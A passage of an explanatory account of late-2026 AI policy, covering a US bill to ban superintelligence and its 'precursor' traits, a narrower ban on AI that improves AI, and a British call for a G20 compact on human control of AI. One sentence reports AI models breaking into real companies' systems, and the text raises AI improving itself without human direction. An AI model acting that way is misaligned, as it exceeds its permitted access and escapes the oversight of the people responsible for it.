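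By late 2026, some politicians were proposing laws against superintelligence, which the Lords had set aside in 2018. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause the development of advanced AI. Covering precursors makes sense if one accepts Bostrom's view that a ban would come too late once a superintelligence existed. It also makes the bill much broader, since existing systems may have some of the traits. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the first step in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

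The bill followed a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems. Its sponsors could therefore point to recent events, while Bostrom in 2014 had to rely mostly on thought experiments. The word "superintelligence" in the bill's title suggests that his vocabulary has lasted, but Tegmark's institute had been campaigning for a ban in the same terms for a year.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham used similar language on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before the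 British AI bill that a parliamentary committee asked for in September.
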